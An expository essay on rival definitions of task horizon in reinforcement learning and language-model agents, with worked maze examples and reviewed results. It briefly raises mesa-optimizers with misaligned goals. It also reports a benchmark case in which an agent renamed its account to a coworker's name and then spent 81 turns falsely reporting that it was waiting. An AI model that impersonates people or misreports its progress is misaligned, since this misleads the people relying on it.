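# Discount factor, episode length and solution depth as rival definitions of task horizon

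## What planning agents do and what "horizon" can mean

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Some agents plan by working out where several courses of action would lead and comparing the results before they act. Others choose an action directly from what they observe. Researchers often say that longer tasks favour the planners. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026), a paper on robot control, credits methods that use a model of the environment with better "long-horizon decision making", and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that choosing one step at a time is adequate over short horizons but fails over long ones. Yet the experiments in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) found that earlier model-based methods, planners among them, failed on three long-horizon tasks. These statements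 may not conflict, because "horizon" can mean how steeply an agent discounts later rewards, how long an attempt lasts, how many moves the shortest solution takes, or how far ahead an agent must look to choose well. A task can be long on one of these measures and short on another, so whether longer tasks favour planners depends on which measure is meant.

Whether long tasks demand search matters for AI safety. If they do, training on them may produce networks that search internally for ways to meet goals of their own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a network a mesa-optimizer and warn that its goal may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

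### A maze of nine squares

A small maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts at the west end of a corridor of four squares, and the square at the east end is a junction. Three squares lie north of the junction, the last of which is the goal, and two lie south, ending at a wall.

The *state* is the square the agent is on. The agent has four *actions*, one for each compass direction, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the goal gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*; every other move gives 0. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for each state. The best policy is to go east from the first three squares and north from all the others.

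What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards still to come, with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next move counts in full, a reward on the move after that is multiplied by 0.9, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. One can also read γ as the assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1−γ at each step.

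A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under some policy. Under the best policy, the square beside the goal is worth 1. The junction, three moves from the goal, is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the start, six moves away, is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59. A *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. At the junction, going north has a Q-value of 0.81 and going south about 0.66, because the detour adds two moves.

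An agent with the correct Q-function does not need to look ahead, because the action with the highest Q-value is best whether the goal is six moves away or six thousand. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that choosing step by step can do arbitrarily badly, but the agent in their proof ranks actions by a local score, which they do not assume reflects future return. The failure therefore comes from a score that leaves out the future, and it can occur in a task of only two steps, since the proof holds for every horizon of at least two. Their experiments do show an effect of length. On questions whose answers lay several links away in a graph of facts, accuracy fell faster with distance for the step-by-step agent than for one that looked ahead. It is unclear how much of that effect would remain with a better score.

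The simplest way to learn the values of states is to finish an episode and record the return that followed each state. *Bootstrapping* updates values during the episode by moving the value of a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value. Suppose that all values in the maze start at 0, that the agent walks the direct route every time, and that each update completely overwrites the old value. After the first episode, only the square beside the goal has a value above 0. The second episode raises the value of the square before it, and the value of the start first rises above 0 in the sixth.

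The agent can speed this up by summing several real rewards before it uses an estimate. The number of rewards it sums is the *backup length*, n. With n = 3 the start gets its correct value in the second episode, and with n = 6 in the first. None of this is planning, because the updates run backwards over steps the agent has already taken.

### Two moments at which to plan

A *model* predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states and rewards. An agent can use rollouts when it has to act or beforehand.

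*Decision-time search* uses them when an action is due. In model predictive control, a standard form of it, the agent considers sequences of h actions and scores each sequence by the rewards that the model predicts along the way plus an estimated value V for the state at the end:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰV(state after h moves)

The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns its own model, searches more selectively. According to Murphy, it grows a tree of continuations from the current state, using a learned policy to narrow the choice of branches and a learned value to estimate the rewards beyond the end of each branch. After about fifty rollouts, it picks an action based on how often the search tried each one.

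In *background planning*, the agent runs its model during training and uses the imagined steps to improve a policy or value function, which it later uses to act without search. DreamerV3 works this way. *HaM-World* (2026), which compares it with two planners, notes that DreamerV3 acts through its learned policy alone and uses its imagined rollouts (15 steps long in the official version) only in training.

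A *model-free agent* has no explicit model to run at either moment. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind trained on Atari games, learns a Q-function by bootstrapping from recorded play and normally takes the action with the highest value. "Model-free" describes what the designers built in, but something like planning may still form inside the network during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this possibility.

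Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of planning by their purpose. Decision-time planning serves only the agent's current state, and the agent usually discards the resulting estimates once it has acted. Background planning improves stored estimates for many states, well before the agent meets them. The two kinds can overlap in practice. Alver and Precup class an agent as a decision-time planner if any of its planning happens online, even when it only runs rollouts of a fixed policy without searching. MuZero searches during play and also trains its policy and value function on the results. An experimenter who "removes search" from MuZero may therefore be removing it from play, from training or from both, and comparisons of the two kinds of planning have to distinguish these cases.

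In the maze, trained agents of all these kinds may walk the same six squares to the goal, so an observer who sees only the walk cannot tell which of them searched. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a system's internal structure, not its behaviour, determines whether it is an optimizer.

### Whose horizon?

At least eight quantities in this setting are called a horizon or treated as one. It helps to sort them by whether they belong to the task, the experimenter's set-up or the agent.

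Two of these meanings of "horizon" are properties of the task, though the second also depends on how the agent values the states it reaches. *Solution depth*, d, is the number of actions in the shortest sequence that solves the task from its starting state, which is six in the maze. *Lookahead depth* is how many steps ahead an agent must examine to pick the right action. If the agent has correct state values, one step is enough on every square. If it ignores everything past the edge of its lookahead, it needs all six steps at the start, because a shorter lookahead finds no reward in any direction and leaves the four actions tied. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the depth required in this second case as the effective planning window, W. The same paper proposes Laidlaw's effective horizon, which is based on valuing the states by random play instead.

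The experimenter sets a *time limit* and an *evaluation discount*, for example 200 moves and γ = 0.9. The discount factor determines the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is the number of steps over which discounted rewards carry most of their weight. Here it is 10. (Many papers call this number the "effective horizon", which can be confused with Laidlaw's term.) Raising γ to 0.99 increases the discount horizon to 100, even though the maze and the best route through it stay the same.

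Episodes can end well before the time limit. With no time limit, a walker that picks directions at random needs 108 moves on average to find the goal of this maze, while a competent one needs six. Episode length therefore depends on the agent's skill as well as the task.

The remaining four are settings of the agent: its training discount, backup length, model rollout length and search depth. The training discount can differ from the evaluation discount. *POMRL* (2022) studies an agent that plans with a model estimated from limited data, and looks for the planning discount that gives the best results under the evaluation discount. The best planning discount rises as the amount of data increases. The paper calls the corresponding 1/(1−γ) the "optimal effective planning horizon", which therefore depends on the agent's data as well as the task.

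Search depth is how far ahead the planner looks, which may be more or less than the task requires. Murphy calls it the "planning horizon". TD-MPC2, a planner for continuous control, looks three steps ahead in its official configuration and relies on a learned value for the rest. *HaM-World* increases its own planner's search depth without changing the task or the trained network. The best depth on four control tasks ranged from 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual depth of 6, and planning took three to five times as much computation.

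The maze, with one possible agent in it, then has all of these horizons at once:

| Quantity | Belongs to | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Solution depth | task | 6 |
| Lookahead depth | task, given a way of valuing states | 1 with correct values; 6 if later rewards count for nothing |
| Time limit | set-up | 200 |
| Evaluation discount | set-up | 0.9 (discount horizon 10) |
| Training discount | agent | 0.8 (discount horizon 5) |
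| Backup length | agent | 3 |
| Rollout length | agent | 4 |
| Search depth | agent | 2 |

Published work uses "horizon" for several different quantities, sometimes within one paper. Textbooks use it to classify tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates finite-horizon tasks, which last a fixed number of steps, from episodic tasks, which end at a terminal state, and infinite-horizon tasks, which continue forever under a discount. This usage is harmless, but confusion starts when the same word describes properties of different things. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "horizon" for a fixed episode length, and "effective horizon" for both 1/(1−γ) and the longest expected time to reach the terminal state. The three quantities play parallel roles in the paper's mathematics, which explains the shared name, but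 they are different numbers. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) refers to an "effective task horizon" set by the discount factor and then to a "true task horizon" whose length can rule out a lower discount, though only the second phrase can describe the task itself.

### "Long-horizon" agents built on language models

The term "horizon" is also used loosely for agents built on language models, in which software lets the model call tools, read the results and continue for many steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents and found that three independent properties were being treated as one. Long-horizon refers to how many decisions or actions a task requires, long-context to how much text a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory to whether a system keeps information from one step or session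 to a later one. For example, a system can complete a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, and a model with a very long context can still start every session with no memory of the last.

The survey also sets aside the "time horizon" popularized by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites METR's estimate that this figure has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. This time horizon measures the agent's ability. A job that takes a person four hours may involve a few hard decisions or thousands of easy ones.

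Even a count of steps can mislead. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. Like the random walker's 108 moves, this is a long record of a task that need not have been long. Instead of counting steps, they call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors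 across repeated interactions. This definition captures what makes such work hard, but it gives no number to compare across tasks.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the fewest effective actions an optimal policy could take to finish it, which is the same as solution depth. Buying a pair of headphones under a price limit on a shopping site, for example, has an intrinsic horizon of eight. They separately define "compositional depth", which counts nested sub-goals and conditional branches. Their benchmark lengthens tasks by raising compositional depth, so the two quantities grow together. They report that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but with this design either the extra actions or the extra structure could be responsible.

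## The discount factor as a measure of horizon

The discount horizon is the easiest horizon to compute, because it follows from γ alone. Over an endless task, the weights on successive rewards add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

An agent that earns 1 on every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as the undiscounted return from earning 1 on each of 1/(1−γ) steps and nothing afterwards. If γ is instead the probability that the interaction continues after each step, the interaction also lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

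The discount horizon is not a sharp edge. When γ is close to 1, about 63% of the total weight falls within it and the other 37% falls on later steps. At γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight. Many control benchmarks run for 1,000 steps, so an agent trained at this common setting has almost no incentive, at the start of an episode, to secure a reward at the end of it. Small changes in γ near 1 make a large difference:

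| γ | Discount horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

### One task, many values of γ

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 that arrives 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 3 × 0.366, or 1.10, so the agent should wait. At γ = 0.98, it is worth 3 × 0.133, or 0.40, so the agent should take the immediate reward. The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.989. Changing γ therefore changes which choice is best but not the length of the task.

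Raising γ does not always favour the more patient choice. In an example from Samiei, Precup and Masset's *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the best choice changes from left to right and back to left as γ rises from 0 to 1.

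In other tasks, such as the maze of nine squares, γ does not affect the best behaviour. The maze is deterministic and its only reward is at the goal, so a route of k moves has a return of γᵏ⁻¹. The shortest route is therefore best for every γ between 0 and 1, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.999. (At γ = 1, all routes that reach the goal tie.) If the corridor is stretched until the goal is 1,000 moves away, the shortest route is still best, even at γ = 0.9, where the discount horizon is only 10. But learning becomes harder, because the value of the start is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so a network would store it as zero.

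The argument depends on every route being certain to succeed. If one method reaches the goal every time in 100 steps and another reaches it 90% of the time in 50, the reliable method is better only when γ is above about 0.998. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general case for tasks with one reward of 1 for success. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it does, its return for γ near 1 is approximately

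p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, the policy more likely to succeed wins, and length only breaks ties. At lower values, a short but unreliable policy can win. This was tested on language models solving maths problems, where each token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning counts as a step. On a set of grade-school problems, a well-chosen discount cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170 and left its accuracy at 91%. Lowering γ further on a smaller model kept shortening answers but could reduce accuracy.

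### Training at a lower discount than the task's own

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when data are scarce, training an agent at a lower γ than the one used to evaluate it can improve the result, even though the agent then maximises a different discounted sum of rewards from the one it is evaluated on.

Their agent estimates a model from n samples of every action in every state, finds the best policy for that model at a planning discount γ, and then faces judgement in the real task at the evaluation discount γₑ. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and has to estimate only where actions lead. The loss is the gap in value between this policy and the truly best one, in the state where the gap is widest. With probability at least 1−δ,

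loss ≤ R × [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SA·P/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ, depending on where the actions lead.

The term in square brackets accounts for the loss from short-sightedness. It equals the difference between the two discount horizons and falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The term with the square root accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the planning discount horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. Raising γ reduces the first term but increases the second, so the bound is usually lowest at an intermediate value of γ, and that value rises with n.

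P explains why a long horizon is risky with little data. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so, ties aside, the same policy is best wherever the actions lead. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. With S states and A actions, there are at least A^(S−2) such policies for a large enough γ. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with many candidates and few samples may overfit by selecting a policy that suits chance patterns in its data.

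The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With ten states, two actions, γ = γₑ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies included, it falls below the largest possible loss only after about 270,000 samples of every action in every state. The important part is its shape, which the experiments reproduced. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, set γₑ to 0.99, and had the agent learn a model from between 5 and 50 short random walks. On average, the best planning discount was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data in almost all of the tasks. In the experiments of *POMRL*, knowledge from earlier, related tasks had the same effect as extra samples.

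A similar trade-off appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but limited time. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, an algorithm that searches a tree of possible futures by sampling them, on a task in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but the best search depth was an intermediate value in a range of up to about 20 steps. It increased as the number of sampled futures grew from 5,000 to 100,000. The tree was only a rough approximation of the future because UCT built it from a limited sample.

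The benefit of a lower discount does not require a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied bootstrapping from a fixed set of recorded steps. They proved that learning with a reduced γ produces exactly the same sequence of updates as learning with γₑ and an added penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. The penalty is λV², with

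λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

For example, training at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 adds a penalty with λ = 0.05. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a standard protection against overfitting. In small grid worlds, lowering γ improved value estimates most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when they came from a process that was slow to move around the whole task. An ordinary penalty on the learned parameters helped about as much. If a generic penalty can replace the lower γ, the improvement is not evidence that the task itself is short.

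The best discount factor can depend on how accurately the agent observes the task, as well as on its data. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common model-free algorithm that learns a policy in small steps using a value function. They tested five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and varied the noise in the sensor readings without changing the physics of the pole. The highest discount factor worked best with exact readings, a lower one could do better with moderate noise, and none allowed the agent to learn with heavy noise.

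Even after long training with full information, the best γ for training depends on how a task spaces its rewards. Samiei and colleagues trained an agent without a neural network to collect 40 items on a grid within 5,000 steps, and judged it by its undiscounted total. The best γ corresponded to a horizon of 16 steps when the items lay in two tight clusters and 32 steps when they were scattered. It was also higher when there were fewer items. So the best γ rises with the quantity of data and the quality of the model, but it also depends on the distance between rewards. In this foraging task, it had very little relation to the 5,000-step limit.

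### Fifteen zones in 2,000 steps

A low training discount becomes costly when an agent has to give up something now for a larger gain much later. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, designed three tasks to study this cost. In each, a simulated robot accelerates and steers across a floor marked with zones, for at most 2,000 steps:

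- In PointTSP, modelled on the travelling salesman problem, the robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. There are 15 factorial orders in which to do it, more than a trillion.
- TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone. If any unvisited zone reaches its deadline, the episode ends.
- In ColourMatch, each visit changes a zone to the next of three colours, and the robot must make all six zones the same colour.

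Learning agents often fail at long tasks because they rarely stumble on any reward. Li and colleagues removed that difficulty by giving the robot a reward of 1 for each new zone in the first two tasks, and rewards for progress towards a match in the third, plus a bonus for time left over at the end. Every episode has a new random layout, so memorising one route does not help. The goal is to maximise the undiscounted total reward.

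They first trained ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. On all three tasks, the agents with a discount below 1 ended with higher *undiscounted* totals than the agent trained directly on that total, and the gap was widest on TimedTSP. They attribute this to variance. When they ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting position, the undiscounted return varied far more as the episode got longer, while the return at γ = 0.99 stayed fairly stable. An agent needs many more samples to estimate the average of such variable returns, and in the meantime its value function can fit the noise of the latest batch.

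They then changed PPO to make its value network predict both the mean and the variance of the return. The network makes smaller corrections where the predicted variance is high. With this change, undiscounted training did about as well as discounted PPO on two tasks and better on TimedTSP, though discounted PPO generally needed fewer steps to learn. The table gives the average undiscounted return over 500 episodes, followed in brackets by the discounted return (γ = 0.99) for the same behaviour. The "Zone-goals" agent has two levels, with one policy that picks the next zone and another that drives there.

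| Agent | PointTSP | TimedTSP | ColourMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained at γ = 0.99 | 23.48 (1.13) | 14.15 (1.12) | 16.45 (0.60) |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 (0.66) | 16.19 (0.67) | 16.33 (0.32) |
| Zone-goals, γ = 1 | 24.24 (0.81) | 21.95 (0.91) | 18.95 (0.93) |

On the first two tasks, the ranking of PPO and Zone-goals depends on the discount used for scoring. PPO was good at collecting rewards early, as it had been trained to do, but this was the wrong objective. Its routes also show this. In one TimedTSP layout, two zones were close to their deadlines at the start. The modified agent went straight to them every time, while discounted PPO always went to the nearest zone first, and most of its runs soon failed. In PointTSP, discounted PPO reached the first few zones faster than Zone-goals but often left outlying ones until last and took longer overall. On ColourMatch, however,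 Zone-goals won on both scores, so discounting cannot be the only thing that held PPO back.

On TimedTSP, the two improvements in the table came without search, so these failures don't prove that the tasks require it. Removing the discount and controlling the variance raised the score by about 2 points, and letting a policy choose between zones raised it by almost 6 more. Zone-goals turns a problem of up to 2,000 motor commands into one of about 15 choices, and its upper policy makes each choice from learned scores. Li and colleagues tested one planner, on PointTSP only. It used a travelling-salesman solver to fix the order of the zones at the start of the episode and a learned policy to do the driving, and it beat every other method on that task. Planning helped there, but the planner had a hand-made description of the problem, and the result doesn't show whether an agent has to search again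 at each step.

### A discount factor that belongs to the task

Experimenters choose most discount factors, but *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines one that the task determines. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that any task with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that stays optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The *Blackwell discount factor*, γ_B, is the lowest threshold above which every optimal policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1, so raising γ further does not change which policies are best.

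The threshold exists because the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. As γ varies, the values of two policies can therefore cross only a finite number of times, unless they are equal for every γ. A finite task has finitely many policies that map each state to one action, so there is a last crossing below 1, and the ranking of these policies stays the same for every γ between that crossing and 1.

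γ_B does not measure the length of a task, even though it has the best claim of any discount factor to belong to the task. It is about 0.989 for the choice between a reward of 1 now and 3 later, about 0.72 for the fork of Samiei and colleagues, and 0 for the maze, where the same policy is best at every γ above 0. It would still be 0 if the maze's corridor were a million squares long.

The threshold γ_B is closer to a measure of how narrowly the best policy outperforms the alternatives. If the delayed reward is 1.01 instead of 3, the delay is still 100 steps, but γ_B rises to about 0.9999 and the corresponding horizon, 1/(1−γ_B), goes from 92 steps to about 10,000. Ayoub and colleagues similarly say that the closer the threshold is to 1, the smaller the margin between the best behaviour and its near rivals.

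The Blackwell discount factor is also very hard to find. Checking that the best policy stays the same across a few values of γ is not enough, since it may change again at a higher value. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, in a task with only two actions, which of two policies is better can change any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A safe alternative is to compute an upper limit on γ_B and use a discount factor above it. They derived the first such limit that holds without assumptions about how the states connect. For the nine-square maze, their formula guarantees only that γ_B is below 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹²⁷, while the true value is 0.

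Better mathematics can tighten the limit, but some tasks do have an extreme threshold. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites families of tasks with random transitions in which 1/(1−γ_B) grows on the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. At that rate, 60 states are enough for a horizon of around a million steps. The amount of data needed to solve a task also grows. For some methods that learn from samples, it rises with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 may require a thousand times as much data.

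Nor is the threshold independent of the agent. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and then merged states, so that an agent could tell apart only eight, six, four, two or one of them. As the agent could distinguish less, γ_B tended to fall. When all the states looked alike it was 0, because there was nothing for the agent to do but pick the action with the best immediate reward on average. (They searched for the threshold in steps of 0.01, which can miss changes between steps or above 0.99.)

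### What γ says about the need for search

The evaluation discount γ limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look. Rewards more than h steps away can make up at most a fraction γʰ of the largest possible return. To keep that fraction below 1%, a planner has to look 44 steps ahead at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps ahead at γ = 0.99.

The ceiling may be far above what a task requires. Consider a website that recommends articles to a stream of visitors, where a recommendation does not affect who comes next or what they like. Even if the evaluation discount is 0.99, an agent that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study such cases in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. When the model is accurate, the loss from a short planning horizon depends on features of the task, such as its rewards and transitions, that cannot be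 inferred from γ alone. In the measure that Lefebvre and Durand adapt from this work, the loss is small when actions have little influence on the next state, or when all states are worth about the same.

A high γ also does not mean that an agent has to search, even when the best action depends on distant rewards. In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 3 later, the later reward is better at γ = 0.99, but an agent with correct Q-values will wait for it without looking ahead.

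A low γ does not make a task easy. Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct digits in a row, and the only reward is 1 for opening it. At γ = 0.5, the discount horizon is 2 steps and the ceiling is 7. The best policy is still to enter the right 20 digits, and an agent with no useful value estimates would have to look all 20 steps ahead to find them. The ceiling doesn't reflect this because it concerns the discounted return. At the first digit, opening the lock is worth only 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.000002, so an agent that never opens it is almost optimal in discounted return. Jiang and colleagues note that users of UCT commonly set its search depth to 1/(1−γ), which would be 2 digits here.

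## Episode length and delayed feedback

The number of steps in an attempt, T, can mean either the steps a task needs or the steps an experimenter allows. This makes it an ambiguous measure of length, even though it seems more direct than the discount factor. Raising the maze's time limit from 200 moves to 2,000 would give a lost agent more time to wander without changing the six moves needed to reach the goal.

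Benchmarks for language-model agents use different units for episode length. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that Vending-Bench runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the decisions are simple. RE-Bench limits runs by clock time, up to eight hours.

### What counts as a step

Even in a single task, T depends on how often the agent chooses an action. Many agents use *action repeat*, holding each chosen action for several simulator steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) mentions a five-minute time limit for Atari games, which is 18,000 frames at 60 frames per second. DQN holds each action for four frames, so it makes at most 4,500 decisions in that time.

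In the maze, an agent that repeats each action three times crosses the corridor with its first decision and reaches the goal with its second. Solution depth falls from six to two, though the maze and the best route are unchanged. Action repeat prevents the agent from choosing a new action at every frame. It also changes what γ means, since a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, with four frames to a decision, is equivalent to about 0.9975 per frame. An experimenter who changes the repeat but not γ therefore changes the agent's objective as well as T.

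### Time limits that the agent cannot see

Some time limits are part of the task. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car waits in a queue nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a driver who always stays in the queue eventually reaches the exit, while one who always overtakes crashes about two times in three. With only nine steps left, always staying in the queue gives a 0.2% chance of reaching the exit, and always overtaking gives a 13% chance. The best action therefore depends on how much time is left, and an agent that cannot observe this cannot always choose the best action.

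An unseen limit also distorts the values that an agent learns by bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. The start is random, so a square may come up with one, two or three steps left. If a move uses up the last step, the agent learns that nothing follows it. Otherwise it adds the discounted value of the next square. An agent without a clock averages these conflicting lessons:

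v(square) = −1 + ⅔ × γ × v(best neighbouring square)

With γ = 0.99, the square next to the larger reward is worth 49, and the formula gives about 31 for a square two moves away, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But the agent cannot make four moves in three steps, so from that distance it should stay put and earn 0 if the other goal is also out of reach. Instead, it sets off for a goal it cannot reach. When Pardo and colleagues gave the agent a separate table of values for each time step, it learned to go to the nearest goal if there was time and to stay put otherwise.

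Other limits exist only to make training convenient, by resetting the agent often so that it sees varied situations. For these limits, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the agent treat the cut-off as an interruption and continue to bootstrap from the state where it stopped. On the same grid, with the same three-step episodes, this agent learns to head for the larger reward from everywhere. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, and with this correction it learned to hop for at least a million steps, 5,000 times the length of a training episode.

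These details affect standard benchmarks. Pardo and colleagues ran PPO on 19 control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps, with and without the remaining time as an input. On several tasks the two versions performed equally well at first, but the version without the time input then stopped improving, because a better agent reaches the time limit more often and so encounters more of the contradictory endings. Without discounting, that version often failed completely. Hidden time limits may therefore also cause trouble at γ = 1, in addition to the noisy returns that Li and colleagues blamed in their zone tasks.

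Treating a time limit as a true ending also makes stored experience misleading. If an agent never leaves its starting square, an episode ends there once every T steps. Once it learns to always move away, episodes no longer end there, so its old records give the wrong probability of an ending. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, a larger replay buffer badly slowed learning when the agent did not bootstrap at the limit, but buffer size hardly mattered when it did. So when an agent does worse in longer episodes, the cause may be a few lines of code that treat a time-out as a terminal state.

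### The number of episodes hardly depends on T

Suppose that the software handles time limits correctly. It still seems obvious that longer episodes should be harder to learn from, and in 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least polynomially with T. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. For a task with S states and A actions, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1−δ, after a number of episodes that is at most a constant times

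S³A³ log²T / ε³ × log(SA/ε) × [S²A log(TS/ε) + log(1/δ)]

T appears in this bound only inside logarithms, so raising T from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the bound by less than eight, whereas a linear dependence would multiply it by 100.

In the first of the proof's two main parts, Wang, Du and colleagues build a finite set of candidate policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible task of the given size. The set is enormous, but the logarithm of its size, which determines how much data it takes to choose among the candidates, grows only with log T.

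The second part tests many candidate policies on the same data. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a list of every outcome it has seen. To test a new policy, it starts at the first state, looks up the policy's action there, takes the first unused outcome from the matching list, moves to the state in that record and repeats. If the lists are long enough, the resulting synthetic episode has exactly the same statistics as a real one. The agent returns to the real task only when a candidate is too likely to run out of records. Longer episodes take more records to simulate, but each real episode also supplies more of them.

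Several assumptions make this possible:

- Rewards are never negative, and the total for an episode is at most 1, whatever T is. If a task pays up to 1 on every step, the theorem applies after dividing all rewards by T. An error of 0.01 then allows the agent to waste 100 steps' worth of reward in a 10,000-step episode.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite and do not grow with T. Without a limit on the number of states, the worst case grows exponentially with T.
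- The task follows the same rules at every step. Otherwise a record from step 3 would be no help at step 300.
- The theorem counts episodes. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps also makes each episode 100 times as long, so the bound on total *steps* rises between 400 and 800 times. An experimenter who fixes the sample budget in steps gives longer tasks fewer attempts.

The second assumption makes the theorem less reassuring than its title suggests. Allowing more time in the nine-square maze raises only T, but lengthening the corridor also raises S, and the bound grows with the fifth power of S. Even for the original maze, S⁵A⁴ is about 15 million, before including the other factors.

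Later work has improved on the result. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines whether even the logarithm is necessary, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removes the dependence on T with a polynomial-time algorithm. The latter also notes that the known lower bound for such tasks is the same as for contextual bandits, which last only one step. In this setting, then, long episodes do not necessarily need more attempts than short ones.

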